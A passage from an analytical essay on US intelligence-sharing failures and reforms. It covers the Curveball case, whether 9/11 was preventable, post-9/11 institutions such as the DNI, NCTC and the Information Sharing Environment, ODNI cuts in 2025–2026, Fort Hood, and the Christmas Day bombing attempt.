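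### The retraction and the new rules

In the summer of 2003, American investigators in Iraq found that Curveball's supposed colleagues had never heard of the project. He had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the project began, and had been abroad at the time of the alleged accident. By the end of October, WINPAC analysts in Iraq were reporting that his story was "all false". Their colleagues in Washington disagreed, and CIA managers wanted to finish the investigation and interview him before retracting anything.

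The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) pointed to two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball's reliability. It argued that their treatment contradicted the Silberman-Robb Commission's finding that nobody had politicised the intelligence. One of the two reported his doubts from Iraq after the invasion, so his case is better evidence of pressure to defend an old judgment than of pressure to reach it before the war.

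Germany finally gave the CIA access to Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and in May the CIA formally declared his reporting fabricated and recalled it. The agency suspected he had lied to win asylum. He still insisted in 2005 that his story was true, but in 2011 he admitted to The Guardian that he had invented it.

By the time of the Silberman-Robb Commission's report, the DIA had begun reissuing a fabricator's reports with a warning or recall notice electronically attached. The CIA's director was working on a similar system for the whole intelligence community. Analysts still had no way to trace which sources had gone into which finished assessments, so they could not easily find and correct everything a bad report had influenced.

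In 2007 the new Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set common standards for analysis. Analysts had to describe the quality and reliability of their sources and explain their uncertainty. A companion directive required them to cite the reports behind their judgments.

The electronic notices would probably have kept the former major's claims out of Powell's speech, but not Curveball's, because nobody had issued a warning about him before the war. The 2007 standards could have helped more by making analysts state in the estimate that the claim about mobile laboratories rested almost entirely on one man, whom no American had questioned directly about them. WINPAC could still have called him credible, but Powell would have known to ask about the reliance on a single source.

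## Would better sharing have prevented the attacks?

In September 2007 Michael McConnell, then the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that "9/11 should have and could have been prevented". According to Reason's *Rant* (2007), he said the authorities had simply failed to connect the dots. This argument needs four premises:

- Government files already held the pieces of the plot.
- Someone could have brought the pieces together.
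- Whoever saw them together would have recognised the plot.
- The government would then have acted in time, and its action would have stopped the attacks.

### The Commission's diagnosis

The 9/11 Commission was more cautious than McConnell. It treated poor sharing as a symptom of nobody being in charge of each case. In its hearings it regularly asked witnesses "Who is the quarterback?", meaning who was directing the case and giving everyone else a role.

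The government lacked what might be called a case owner, a named person or unit with the duty to pursue a threat across organisations and the authority to call in what others held. The 9/11 Commission wanted this person to gather intelligence from across the government, which is information sharing, but also to do work that is not: assign tasks to the agencies, track their progress and quickly take obstacles to someone who could remove them.

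The commissioners also distinguished cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks others for help, from joint action, in which people from several agencies define it together from the start. In January 2000 the CIA treated the Kuala Lumpur meeting as a foreign surveillance operation, which may be why it did not ask anyone to watch for the men at American airports.

A memo by Tenet shows that sharing a message can achieve little when nobody is responsible for acting on it. In December 1998 he wrote of al-Qaeda, "We are at war", and said he wanted no resources or people spared. His deputy for community management faxed the memo to the heads of the major intelligence agencies. The 9/11 Commission found that the NSA's director believed it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that neither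 Tenet nor his deputy director followed it with a comprehensive plan.

The Commission sorted the government's failures into four kinds: imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Better sharing would have helped mostly with management. It would probably not have changed policy much, because al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks and officials under both Clinton and Bush considered an invasion of Afghanistan practically inconceivable. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had adopted it immediately. Sharing alone would also not have fixed the country's air defences, which were set up to meet threats from abroad. Military planners had considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped it partly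 because it seemed too unrealistic.

### Did the agencies have the pieces?

U.S. agencies had some of the clues before the attacks. Besides the hijackers' trail, the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest, the CIA had reports about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had proposed the plot to Bin Ladin. In June 2001 a source reported that a man called Khaled was recruiting people to travel to the United States, where colleagues were supposedly already waiting for them. The CIA identified Khaled as Mohammed. It was also studying a man called Mukhtar, who was evidently planning attacks. On 28 August a cable reported that Mukhtar was Mohammed's nickname, but according to the 9/11 Commission, nobody connected it with the earlier reports. The CIA had given Mohammed's case to a branch that hunted fugitives, and no unit was responsible for analyzing new information about him.

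Other information, including the time and place of the attacks, was not in American files. Most of that summer's threat reports suggested targets overseas. Britain did not obtain intelligence until 13 September that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp.

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, emphasizes such gaps in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He argues that governments prevent attacks when they collect precise intelligence and have leaders who will listen to it, according to a Belfer Center notice for a talk about the book. He disputes the usual view that warnings get lost among irrelevant reports and officials lack the imagination to put them together. Dahl compares failures such as Pearl Harbor with successes such as the battle of Midway six months later, and lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012. This comparison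 is sensible because someone who studies only failures cannot tell whether the successes were just as confusing at the time.

Dahl told START, a consortium of terrorism researchers, about an intelligence officer who expected another Japanese raid on Hawaii but had not fully broken the code. His commanders said there were no indications of an attack. That night two Japanese aircraft bombed Honolulu, but the bombs exploded harmlessly.

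In a review for the CIA's journal, agency historian Burkett (2017) admired Dahl's book but thought it expected too much of intelligence officers. If leaders reject a warning, Dahl concludes that it was not clear or specific enough. That part of his theory is also hard to disprove, because one can call any rejected warning too vague.

The CIA knew specific details about two of the attackers, including their names, a visa and a flight to Los Angeles, although Dahl is right that nobody had precise intelligence about the attacks themselves. If officers had followed up on those details, they might have collected some of the missing intelligence, so it is difficult to separate a failure to collect from a failure to share.

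### Could anyone have brought them together?

The best evidence that the government could pool its information comes from the millennium alert of December 1999. Officials were already worried that the "Y2K" bug could make computers fail when the year changed to 2000. Then Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists who were planning bombings, and an American customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border.

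For a few weeks around the start of 2000, the FBI, which usually shared almost nothing, passed on a remarkable amount of information about terrorism. Intelligence reached airport managers and local police who had never seen such material before. Ressam's arrest dominated television news for a week, and worried citizens swamped FBI field offices with calls. The 9/11 Commission thought the shared information mattered at least as much as the fear of Y2K in raising the alarm. In the summer of 2001 Tenet tried to raise a similar alarm, but almost everything about the new threat was secret.

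The alert shows that the legal and technical barriers could be overcome. But officials shared so freely partly because they had just caught terrorists with real plans, so the arrests may have caused the sharing rather than the other way round. In early January 2000, during the last days of the alert, a CIA supervisor put the message about Mihdhar's visa on hold and the agency lost him in Bangkok. Even when sharing was at its most open before the attacks, his case did not reach the people who could have stopped him at the border.

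The CIA Office of Inspector General found no "single point of failure" and no "silver bullet" that would have let the agencies predict or prevent the attacks. It did conclude that officers would have had a more informed context for that summer's threat reports if they had been able to see and analyse everything the government held, which is a much weaker claim than McConnell's.

### Signals, noise and false alarms

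Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, the classic account of why people miss warnings, distinguishes "signals", the clues that point to an attack, from "noise", the irrelevant or misleading reports around them. The 9/11 Commission quoted her remark that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals". An article from the Hoover Institution mentions 33 communications in the summer of 2001 that indicated a "possible, imminent terrorist attack", but Clarke estimated that the warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorist threats numbered in the tens or even hundreds of thousands.

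A hypothetical example shows how much irrelevant reports matter. Suppose the agencies hold 100,000 reports, 10 of which are true fragments of a plot, and have a very good filter that flags 90 percent of the true fragments and only 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 9 true fragments and about 1,000 irrelevant reports, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags will be real. If each flag takes an analyst a day to check, a team of ten will need about 100 working days. If the agencies then share another 100,000 reports that contain nothing about the plot, the filter will produce about 2,009 flags, and still only 9 will be real.

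Pooling reports about one named person works much better. Suppose three of the true fragments concern the same plotter, and the 99,990 irrelevant reports concern 33,330 innocent people, three reports on each. If a different agency holds each of a person's three reports, no agency can see more than one flag on that person. Once the agencies combine their reports by name, they can look for people with several flags.

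| Flags needed before someone investigates | Chance of catching the plotter | Innocent people investigated, on average |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99.9% | About 990 |
| At least two | 97% | About 10 |
| All three | 73% | 0.03 |

With a threshold of two flags, the investigators have a list of about 11 names that very probably includes the plotter. The list is short because innocent people rarely trigger two false alarms, even though no single report has become more convincing.

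The calculation assumes that the false alarms are independent. If one malicious informant supplied all three reports on an innocent man, the three are worth little more than one report, as with Curveball's hundred reports. The reports must also use the same name, or someone must work out that different names belong to one person. Nobody did this in time for Mukhtar or for Mihdhar's companion "Alhazmi", though a case owner would have had a reason to try.

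Pooling information by name would have helped most with Mihdhar, since the NSA, the CIA and the State Department each had some about him. It would have helped less with the flight students, because the Phoenix memo did not mention Moussaoui. Someone would have had to be interested in flight training itself to connect those cases.

### Who was looking for flight students?

After Pearl Harbor, the intelligence agencies developed methods for avoiding surprise attacks, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. Analysts were to imagine how an enemy might attack, identify signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those signs, and propose defences. The 9/11 Commission found that the agencies had not regularly applied these methods to al-Qaeda, except to its efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

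The Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. The commissioners believed that such an analysis would soon have identified al-Qaeda's difficulty in finding a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious warning sign, and the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest would have been evidence of the kind analysts were already looking for.

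This argument is persuasive but benefits from hindsight. A similar exercise would have identified signs of attacks by truck bomb, boat and many other methods, and Clarke thought a warning about suicide hijackings would have been just one more speculative theory. The FAA's intelligence office considered a "suicide hijacking operation" in August 1999 but judged one unlikely because the hijackers could not use it to negotiate the release of prisoners. Still, very few terrorist suspects were probably learning to fly large jets, so this sign would have been easier to watch for than most.

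### Would action have stopped the plot?

The 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting Mihdhar and Hazmi would by itself have prevented the attacks. Neither was a pilot, and al-Qaeda adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country. The FBI might have learned more by letting the two men in and following them patiently, though it might also have lost them.

Many FBI witnesses said that if agents had found Mihdhar in August 2001, they could only have followed him onto the plane. The Commission disagreed, arguing that the FBI could have held Mihdhar and Hazmi for immigration violations or as material witnesses in the *Cole* case, and that their detention alone might have derailed the plan.

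The commissioners also thought that publicity about Moussaoui's arrest and a possible hijacking might have disrupted the plot, which would have required much wider disclosure than sharing among agencies. Investigators could conceivably have traced Moussaoui to the core of the conspiracy through an al-Qaeda member who had sent him money, but they would have needed quick and substantial help from Germany.

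Domestic agencies were also poorly prepared to act on a warning. Officials briefed several of them on 5 July 2001, mostly about threats overseas, and told them they could not issue advisories based on the briefing. Nobody asked how they planned to respond. The FAA could have ordered stricter security, but none of its directives that summer tightened checks at airports or on board aircraft.

The 9/11 Commission listed ten opportunities to disrupt the plot that the government missed between January 2000 and August 2001. If each had independently had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would have succeeded would have been about 65 percent. The real figure is unknown, and the opportunities were not independent, since several were missed because the same unit was overworked and no one was in charge of the case. One improvement, such as putting someone in charge of finding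 Mihdhar, could therefore have made several of them more likely to succeed.

### Was surprise unavoidable?

The political scientist Richard Betts had argued since the 1970s that intelligence failures are inevitable. The evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, and a reform that prevents one kind of mistake often encourages another. If officials respond to every warning, for instance, they will soon get used to false alarms and ignore the next warning.

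Richard Posner reached a similar conclusion in his 2005 book *Preventing Surprise Attacks*. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, summarised its message as "frankly pessimistic": there are strong limits, probably already reached, on what a government can do to prevent such attacks. The Hoover Institution, the book's co-publisher, said Posner found the Commission's analysis superficial and its faith in central control exaggerated. He also suspected that the Commission's task of recommending reforms, which gave it some reason to find fault with the existing organisation, had coloured its explanation of the attacks. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Intelligence reform is falling short* takes up this point.

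Paul Pillar, a former senior official at the Counterterrorist Center, accused the Commission of playing down the agencies' strategic analysis. The Commission acknowledged "a number of very good analytical papers" between 1998 and 2001. But it found no complete portrait of Bin Ladin's strategy, and the head of the center's new branch for strategic assessments started work only on 10 September 2001. Pillar was also defending his own record. Shortly before the attacks, he had written that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism as a fight against "catastrophic" terrorism.

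Zegart, who had counted the reform proposals that the government ignored, thought the failure had more to do with how the agencies were organised than with the inherent difficulty of warning. Russ Travers of the Defense Intelligence Agency was among those who had noticed the weaknesses early. In *The Coming Intelligence Failure*, written in the 1990s, he imagined that in 2001 the agencies would have the facts in their files, but their analysis would be too fragmented for anyone to see what the facts meant. He did not predict the attacks, and he allowed for so many kinds of failure that one was likely to happen, but his diagnosis closely resembles what investigators later found.

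Betts and Posner are probably right that some surprise attacks will succeed whatever a government does, but that does not mean this one had to. Sharing alone would probably not have prevented it, since dozens of people at the CIA had access to the crucial cables and none of them acted effectively. Sharing would have had a real chance of preventing it if one officer had also been responsible for the case. Posner's objections to centralisation have little force against this arrangement, because Tenet could have put one officer in charge of finding Mihdhar in January 2000 without reorganising the agencies.

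## What did the reforms after 9/11 change?

Between 2001 and 2009, Congress, the White House and the courts removed legal barriers to sharing intelligence, set up new offices and told agencies to make their records easier to find. The new offices generally got access to other agencies' information, but much less control over those agencies' staff and money.

### The end of the wall

President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001. It let investigators give intelligence officials material from grand juries and criminal wiretaps, which secrecy rules had largely kept inside law enforcement. It also loosened the test for a FISA wiretap by requiring only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, and it expressly allowed intelligence agents to consult criminal investigators.

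In March 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft issued procedures that let prosecutors advise on starting, running and expanding intelligence wiretaps. The FISA court accepted only part of them. In May it ruled that prosecutors must not direct or control the surveillance, and that the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review must be invited to their meetings with the FBI.

The government appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, a panel of three judges that had never heard a case. In November 2002 the panel threw out these restrictions and held that the 1978 act had never required the wall. The government could now get a FISA wiretap even if it mainly hoped to prosecute the target for terrorism or spying, as long as it also had a realistic option of dealing with him other than by prosecuting him. It could not use a wiretap solely to gather evidence of past crimes.

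After this ruling, nobody could have cited the wall to keep the *Cole* investigators out of the search for Mihdhar. But they had already been entitled to join the search in August 2001, so much of the ruling's value lay in making the rules clear. The ruling did not affect originator control, and agencies could still restrict their reports for reasons unrelated to the wall.

### A centre for terrorism

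Before the attacks, no office had the job of combining foreign and domestic intelligence on terrorism. In 2002 Congress gave much of this work to the new Department of Homeland Security. A few months later President Bush announced a separate Terrorist Threat Integration Center, which brought together staff from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies and reported to the Director of Central Intelligence.

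The Markle Foundation's *Creating a Trusted Network for Homeland Security* (2003) reported that this left federal and local officials unsure which body was responsible for what. It also found the center too focused on writing threat reports for the president. An intelligence official told a member of the foundation's task force that the president's report was good, but "it won't save anyone's life".

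The center could read other agencies' files but had no authority over their operations. If its analysts had noticed a man like Mihdhar, they could have written about him but not assigned anyone to find him. The 9/11 Commission wanted to replace the center with a National Counterterrorism Center that would combine analysis with planning, as the military's joint commands do. In the commission's example, the NSA discovers that a suspected terrorist is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The new center would work out who he was and assign tasks to the CIA abroad, to Homeland Security at the borders and to the FBI. It would also be responsible for the progress of the case, as no one had been for Mihdhar's.

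President Bush set up the National Counterterrorism Center by executive order in August 2004, and that December he signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which gave it a basis in law. The center can assign roles to agencies but cannot direct their operations. The 9/11 Commission had accepted that limit, but it had also wanted the center's head to have a say in choosing the people who ran counterterrorism at the CIA, the FBI, the State Department and two military commands, because otherwise he might have "great nominal authority and little real power". Congress left that proposal out of the act. The act also describes the center's job as "strategic operational planning", which sounds more like drawing up plans for the whole government than running the search for one traveller.

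### The Director of National Intelligence

According to the 9/11 Commission, the Director of Central Intelligence had too many jobs, and managing the other agencies was usually the one he neglected. The 2004 act gave the task of managing the agencies to a new Director of National Intelligence, who would also advise the president but would not run the CIA.

The commissioners wanted Congress to give the intelligence budget directly to the new director, who could move money between agencies as priorities changed. Congress granted only part of this authority. The director determines the budget that goes to Congress, but the money for the NSA and the other large Pentagon agencies still goes through the Defense Department. Under the 2004 act, the director needed the consent of a department or agency's head to move out $150 million or more in a year, or 5 percent or more of its intelligence funds.

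The director's powers over staff were similarly limited. When he set up a new intelligence center, he could transfer up to 100 people to it in its first year. The defense secretary needed the director's agreement before recommending a new head of the NSA, but the director could not dismiss the current one. The Pentagon's allies in the House had worried that military commanders might lose their first claim on satellites and intercepts. The final act therefore required the president to issue guidelines that would not "abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads, and a cabinet secretary could cite this requirement to resist requests from the director that he considered excessive.

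The director had more freedom to set common rules. He could issue standards for analysis, classification and computer systems, and require service in another agency for promotion to senior posts.

The 9/11 Commission warned that the new director and center would not succeed unless Congress reformed its own oversight. The leaders of the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and Congress largely kept this arrangement.

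### Task forces and fusion centers

A local police officer with no access to federal intelligence may well be the first official to meet a terrorist. The FBI's joint terrorism task forces put local police and federal agents on the same investigations. The first dates from 1980, and by late 2003 there were 84, more than twice as many as before the attacks. Police officers on a task force could read FBI material that their colleagues could not, but the Markle Foundation pointed out that they needed the FBI's permission to share it with their own departments.

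Fusion centers, which the states own and run, give them their own channel for sharing intelligence with the federal government. Congress endorsed a national network of these centers in 2007. Their analysts combine federal warnings with reports from local police and other agencies, but the centers cannot require a federal agency to send them information. They also send suspicious activity reports to the federal government. *Counterterrorism* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes how an analyst or officer first checks the observed behaviour against a list of criteria, then judges from the context whether it might be connected with terrorism.

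The FBI kept the job of collecting intelligence inside the United States. The 9/11 Commission considered a separate domestic agency, sometimes called an "American MI5" after the British security service, but decided that another agency would make sharing harder. With the wall between criminal and intelligence investigations gone, the FBI could also assign both kinds of agents to the same suspect.

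### One watchlist

In April 2003, nine federal agencies were keeping twelve watchlists with different contents and rules for sharing them. That September, President Bush ordered the government to consolidate them. A Terrorist Screening Center, run by the FBI, was due to open in December.

The consolidated terrorist watchlist contains unclassified identifying details such as names, birth dates and fingerprints. The intelligence that explains why someone is on it stays in a classified database at the National Counterterrorism Center. A police officer making a traffic stop can therefore learn that the driver may be on the list, and call the Terrorist Screening Center for instructions, without learning which informant named the driver.

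The single watchlist addressed the gap between the FAA's no-fly list and the State Department's watchlist. But someone still has to nominate each person, and the CIA had long failed to nominate Mihdhar and Hazmi. A single list also spreads mistakes further. The Markle Foundation noted in late 2003 that the government still had no common rules for adding people, correcting errors or removing the innocent.

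### The Markle design

The watchlist shares a few facts about each person. The 9/11 Commission wanted something similar for intelligence reports in general. It took much of the design from the Markle Foundation's task force, whose members included former officials, technology executives and civil liberties lawyers.

The Markle Foundation proposed that each agency keep its own records and publish entries about them in shared directories, much as a library catalogue lists books without reproducing them. A user could discover that a record existed without being able to read it. The foundation opposed putting everything into one database in Washington, because the copies would soon be out of date and the database would be a single point of failure. It also opposed showing everything to everyone, which would overwhelm readers, increase the risk of leaks and threaten civil liberties.

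The design would also change how agencies wrote reports. They usually wrote a classified report first and removed the sensitive parts later if another agency needed a version. The task force wanted agencies to write the shareable versions at the start, with a tear line between each version and the next. The network would control access to each record based on who the user was and what they were working on, and keep a tamper-resistant log of every search and every record read.

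Suppose the NSA intercepts a call in which a suspected bomb-maker named Lang says he is flying to Boston.

1. An NSA officer writes three versions of the report. The unclassified one gives Lang's name and description and asks police and border inspectors to watch for him. The Secret version adds his travel plans and the suspicion about bombs. The Top Secret version reveals whose phone the NSA is tapping.
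2. The officer adds an entry to the shared directory with Lang's name, the date, the city and a contact at the NSA. The report itself stays in the NSA's database.
3. A week later a Boston detective on a joint terrorism task force investigates a rented garage and searches for the tenant's name, which is Lang. The directory points her to the report. The network checks her identity, clearance and assignment, and opens the Secret version.
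4. She wants to know how sure the NSA is that the caller was Lang. The answer is in the Top Secret version, which she cannot open, so she asks the contact, who can reply without telling her about the phone.
5. The log records all this. It also shows the NSA that someone in Boston is interested in Lang, and an analyst calls her to ask why.

Under the old rules, the detective would have had to know that the NSA had a report before she could ask for it, but here she needs only a name and a reason to search. Busy people may not run even that search, so the Markle Foundation also wanted software that would continually compare new information with the watchlists and alert the right people to a match.

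The log would also help if the NSA got the wrong man, because it would show who had read the report and which later assessments relied on it, so that someone could correct them all. The task force gave the example of the 2002 Washington-area sniper attacks, when a mistaken report of a white truck sent police and the public looking for the wrong vehicle. Such a log would have been even more useful in the Curveball case.

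But a directory entry alone would sometimes reveal the source, for instance by showing that the CIA has a report on a meeting of four people. Originators would control what they listed, and some would probably leave out their most sensitive records, which are also among the hardest for outsiders to know about.

### The Information Sharing Environment

Section 1016 of the 2004 act required the president to create an "Information Sharing Environment" to link federal agencies with state and local governments and private companies for sharing intelligence on terrorism. It was to consist of common policies and technical standards that would connect existing systems, rather than a new computer network. The act also required a program manager, who could issue standards, resolve disputes between agencies and report to Congress on their progress. The agencies kept their own systems and the money to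 run them.

The Markle Foundation's *Mobilizing Information to Prevent Terrorism* (2006) said that Congress had enacted the key features of the foundation's design, but that systematic, trusted sharing was "more of an aspiration than a reality". It blamed turf wars, incompatible technology and fading commitment.

### The "responsibility to provide"

In January 2009 the Director of National Intelligence, Michael McConnell, used his power to set common rules by issuing Intelligence Community Directive 501. It required agencies to treat their intelligence as a national asset and gave them a "responsibility to provide" it. Agencies had to let authorised intelligence staff discover what material they held, unless they obtained an exemption for especially sensitive material. Staff had a duty to search for the intelligence their work required and to request it.

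The directive kept discovery separate from access, so an analyst who found a record might still have to ask for its contents. But the holder now needed a reason to refuse, such as danger to a source or harm to a criminal investigation. If they could not agree, the dispute could go up to the director. This was closer to need-to-share than anything before it, though it applied only to the intelligence agencies and gave visa officers and local detectives no right to search.

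Obama's secrecy order, issued that December, reversed the old third agency rule. An agency that receives classified information can now pass it to another agency whose staff meet the usual conditions, unless the originator has marked it ORCON to require permission, which is still a large exception. The Federation of American Scientists had pointed out two smaller, earlier steps. A 2003 order allowed emergency disclosure of classified information to people without clearances, and a marking called RELIDO let officials other than the originator decide whether to disclose a report.

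Analysts also got a way to share work before it was finished. Intellipedia, which began as a pilot in 2005, is an internal encyclopedia that runs on the same software as Wikipedia, with separate versions for Top Secret, Secret and unclassified networks. Contributors sign their edits and may argue for their own agency's view, so analysts can find colleagues working on the same subject and disagree with them early. But its articles have no official standing, and each agency kept its own process for writing the reports that reach policymakers.

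### How much of the design was built

In 2013 officials drew up a plan with 16 objectives for completing the Information Sharing Environment. According to GAO, agencies had finished 13 of them by 2017. The other three were essential to the Markle design: labelling data in a standard way, giving users digital credentials that every agency would accept, and agreeing on rules for discovery and access. To open the report automatically in the Boston example, the network would need the labels to identify what the record contained, the credentials to identify the detective, and the rules to determine whether she was allowed to read it. Pilot projects continued after 2017, but by 2023 nobody had assessed how much work remained.

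| Part of the design | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Content separated from source | Enacted in 2004, but only "to the extent practicable" |
| Discovery across agencies | Required of the intelligence agencies in 2009; a government-wide policy was still unfinished in 2017 |
| Access controlled record by record | Enacted as a goal; common labels and credentials were still unfinished in 2017 |
| Audit trail | Enacted as a requirement, but agencies kept separate logs |
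| Searches of private companies' records under public rules | Not built as proposed |
| One standard for using information about Americans and foreigners | Proposed in 2006 and not adopted |

The last two parts depended more on public consent than on technology. The Markle Foundation believed that airline bookings, addresses and phone numbers could have linked the hijackers to one another, starting from Mihdhar and Hazmi, but it wanted the president to publish rules before such searches began. The Pentagon had already started a research programme called Total Information Awareness. Its officials never made clear whether they would search companies' records only for known suspects or look for suspicious patterns in everyone's records. Congress cut off the programme's funding in September 2003.

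The Markle Foundation later proposed an "authorized use" standard. Officials' access to lawfully collected information would depend on what they needed it for, not on the nationality of the person concerned or where the information was collected. This would have made it easier to follow someone like Mihdhar from Malaysia to California, but it would also have weakened a boundary that protected Americans from their own government's foreign intelligence agencies. The government largely kept the distinctions based on nationality and place of collection.

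## Did the reforms work, and what did they cost?

In 2005 GAO added terrorism information sharing to its High-Risk List of federal activities that are especially prone to mismanagement or need major change. It removed the area in 2017, the only one removed that year, citing "significant strides" in sharing at home and abroad (GAO 2017). But in June 2023 GAO reported that the Information Sharing Environment had lacked a program manager since 2017. As a result, nobody knew what its later projects had achieved.

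### What the auditors could measure

GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2017) gives five criteria for removing an issue from its high-risk list: committed leadership, enough capacity, an action plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. The first four concern how well agencies manage a problem, so agencies could do well on them by carrying out their plan for sharing information, whether or not the plan made attacks easier to stop.

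The program manager resigned the same year GAO took the subject off the list. His office had already lost some independence. ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, moved the office under another ODNI branch in June 2016 and cut its budget by 21 percent the following year. ODNI told Congress that the merger had made both offices more effective. Officials inside and outside the federal government told GAO that the manager's departure had removed effective oversight and someone with the authority to settle disputes over access.

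In one of the pilot projects that continued after he left, ODNI and the Justice Department began adding information from state and local databases to watchlist records in 2019. The plan for labelling data had four unmet milestones, and no one checked whether the pilot had met any of them. Homeland Security's intelligence office and the FBI told GAO that they had not assessed progress, and Justice Department officials said that doing so was ODNI's job. As in the search for Mihdhar, several agencies were working on the reform and nobody was in charge.

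In December 2020 Congress made it harder to fill the vacant post of manager of the Information Sharing Environment. It barred the president from delegating responsibility for the Environment to the Director of National Intelligence, but left the director with the legal duty to appoint its manager. GAO asked Congress to clarify the law, but Congress had not done so by August 2023. GAO also recommended that the White House's homeland security adviser get a manager named and have the new manager assess the agencies' progress. The adviser did not respond to the first recommendation and, according to GAO, rejected the second.

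The cost is unknown too. In 2013, ODNI stopped trying to separate spending on the Information Sharing Environment from agencies' other technology budgets. Agencies had argued that sharing was part of their daily work, and GAO accepted this. That view is reasonable, but it leaves no spending figure to compare with the benefits.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Director of National Intelligence's office had about 2,000 employees when Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025. In August 2025 its director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan called ODNI 2.0 to cut the workforce by nearly half. The plan moved the core work of three centers, on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats, into other parts of the office, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. About 1,300 people remained when Gabbard left in June 2026. Bill Pulte,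 a housing finance regulator with no national security experience, then became acting director and carried out four rounds of layoffs by late July. *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) relays a November NBC News report that put the workforce below 1,000.

Many of those who left ODNI stayed in government. In the first round of departures under Pulte, 45 career officials on loan from other agencies returned to them (Lillis, Cohen and Holmes, 2026, *Trump’s acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees*). Their return does little to prevent a loss of intelligence expertise if the purpose of the loans was to have people from different agencies read the same material. It was an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA who finally understood the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles.

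The National Counterterrorism Center seems to have avoided the heaviest cuts. In June a source told NBC News that Pulte had ordered staff to identify 400 of the center's employees for dismissal (Lyn, 2026, *Trump administration conducting mass firings at top US intelligence agency*), but officials said in July that the cuts had not significantly affected it. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* described much heavier damage to the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies. The council had lost about 20 people.

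People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the CIA had also stopped contributing to some of the council's assessments because of a feud with Gabbard's office (*U.S. intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director*). This is more worrying than the headcount, because a smaller office could still coordinate agencies that wanted to work together. Republicans such as Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, had long argued that ODNI was bloated, and leading Democrats on the intelligence committees agreed that it had room for some cuts. Steven Cash, a former CIA and Homeland Security official, told NPR that the gains in information sharing since 2001 were probably all gone (*Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, WYSO, 2026). Cash leads a group of former officials who oppose Trump's policies, and he gave no example of a report that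 had failed to reach someone.

By November, Jay Clayton, the Senate-confirmed director who replaced Pulte, had begun asking some of the loaned staff to return. He also chairs the White House Super Intelligence Force, and a White House official told MeriTalk on 23 November that he would serve as acting national cyber director as well (*Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). The 9/11 Commission had proposed Clayton's post partly because the previous head of the intelligence community had too many jobs.

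### Fort Hood

On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas. The FBI had known for almost a year that he was writing to Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher in Yemen with ties to al-Qaeda. A commission led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, published a detailed account of the case in 2012.

Agents in San Diego were monitoring Awlaki's messages and considered reporting Hasan's to other agencies. They looked Hasan up in a military database and misread "Comm Officer", which meant commissioned officer, as "communications officer". They did not circulate the report because they feared he might see it, and sent a lead to the FBI's Washington office instead. A Defense Department investigator on the joint terrorism task force there left the lead until it was due, dealt with it in a day and decided not to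 interview Hasan or his superiors. Hasan's personnel file praised his research on Islam. The investigator did not know about the FBI database that held Hasan's later messages to Awlaki.

Hasan's Army instructors and colleagues had heard him defend suicide bombing, the Senate homeland security committee reported in *A Ticking Time Bomb* (2011), but his evaluations left this out. The committee concluded that the FBI and the Defense Department together had enough information to detect his radicalisation.

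Both sharing and synthesis failed in Hasan's case. What the Army knew about him never reached the FBI, and the FBI never pieced his messages together. The lead had nevertheless reached a military investigator working in an FBI office, which is what the joint task forces were for. Investigators in San Diego considered his work inadequate and complained, but then let the matter drop.

### The Christmas Day bomb

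Seven weeks after Fort Hood, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, tried to detonate a bomb in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. The bomb caught fire but didn't explode, and passengers overpowered him.

In November Abdulmutallab's father had told the American embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son was with extremists in Yemen. The embassy reported the warning to Washington but misspelled the son's name, so State Department staff did not discover that he had an American visa. The National Counterterrorism Center put him in its classified database, but staff thought they had too little information to add him to the watchlist. The agencies separately had intelligence that al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch wanted to attack the United States, and fragments of information about a Nigerian.

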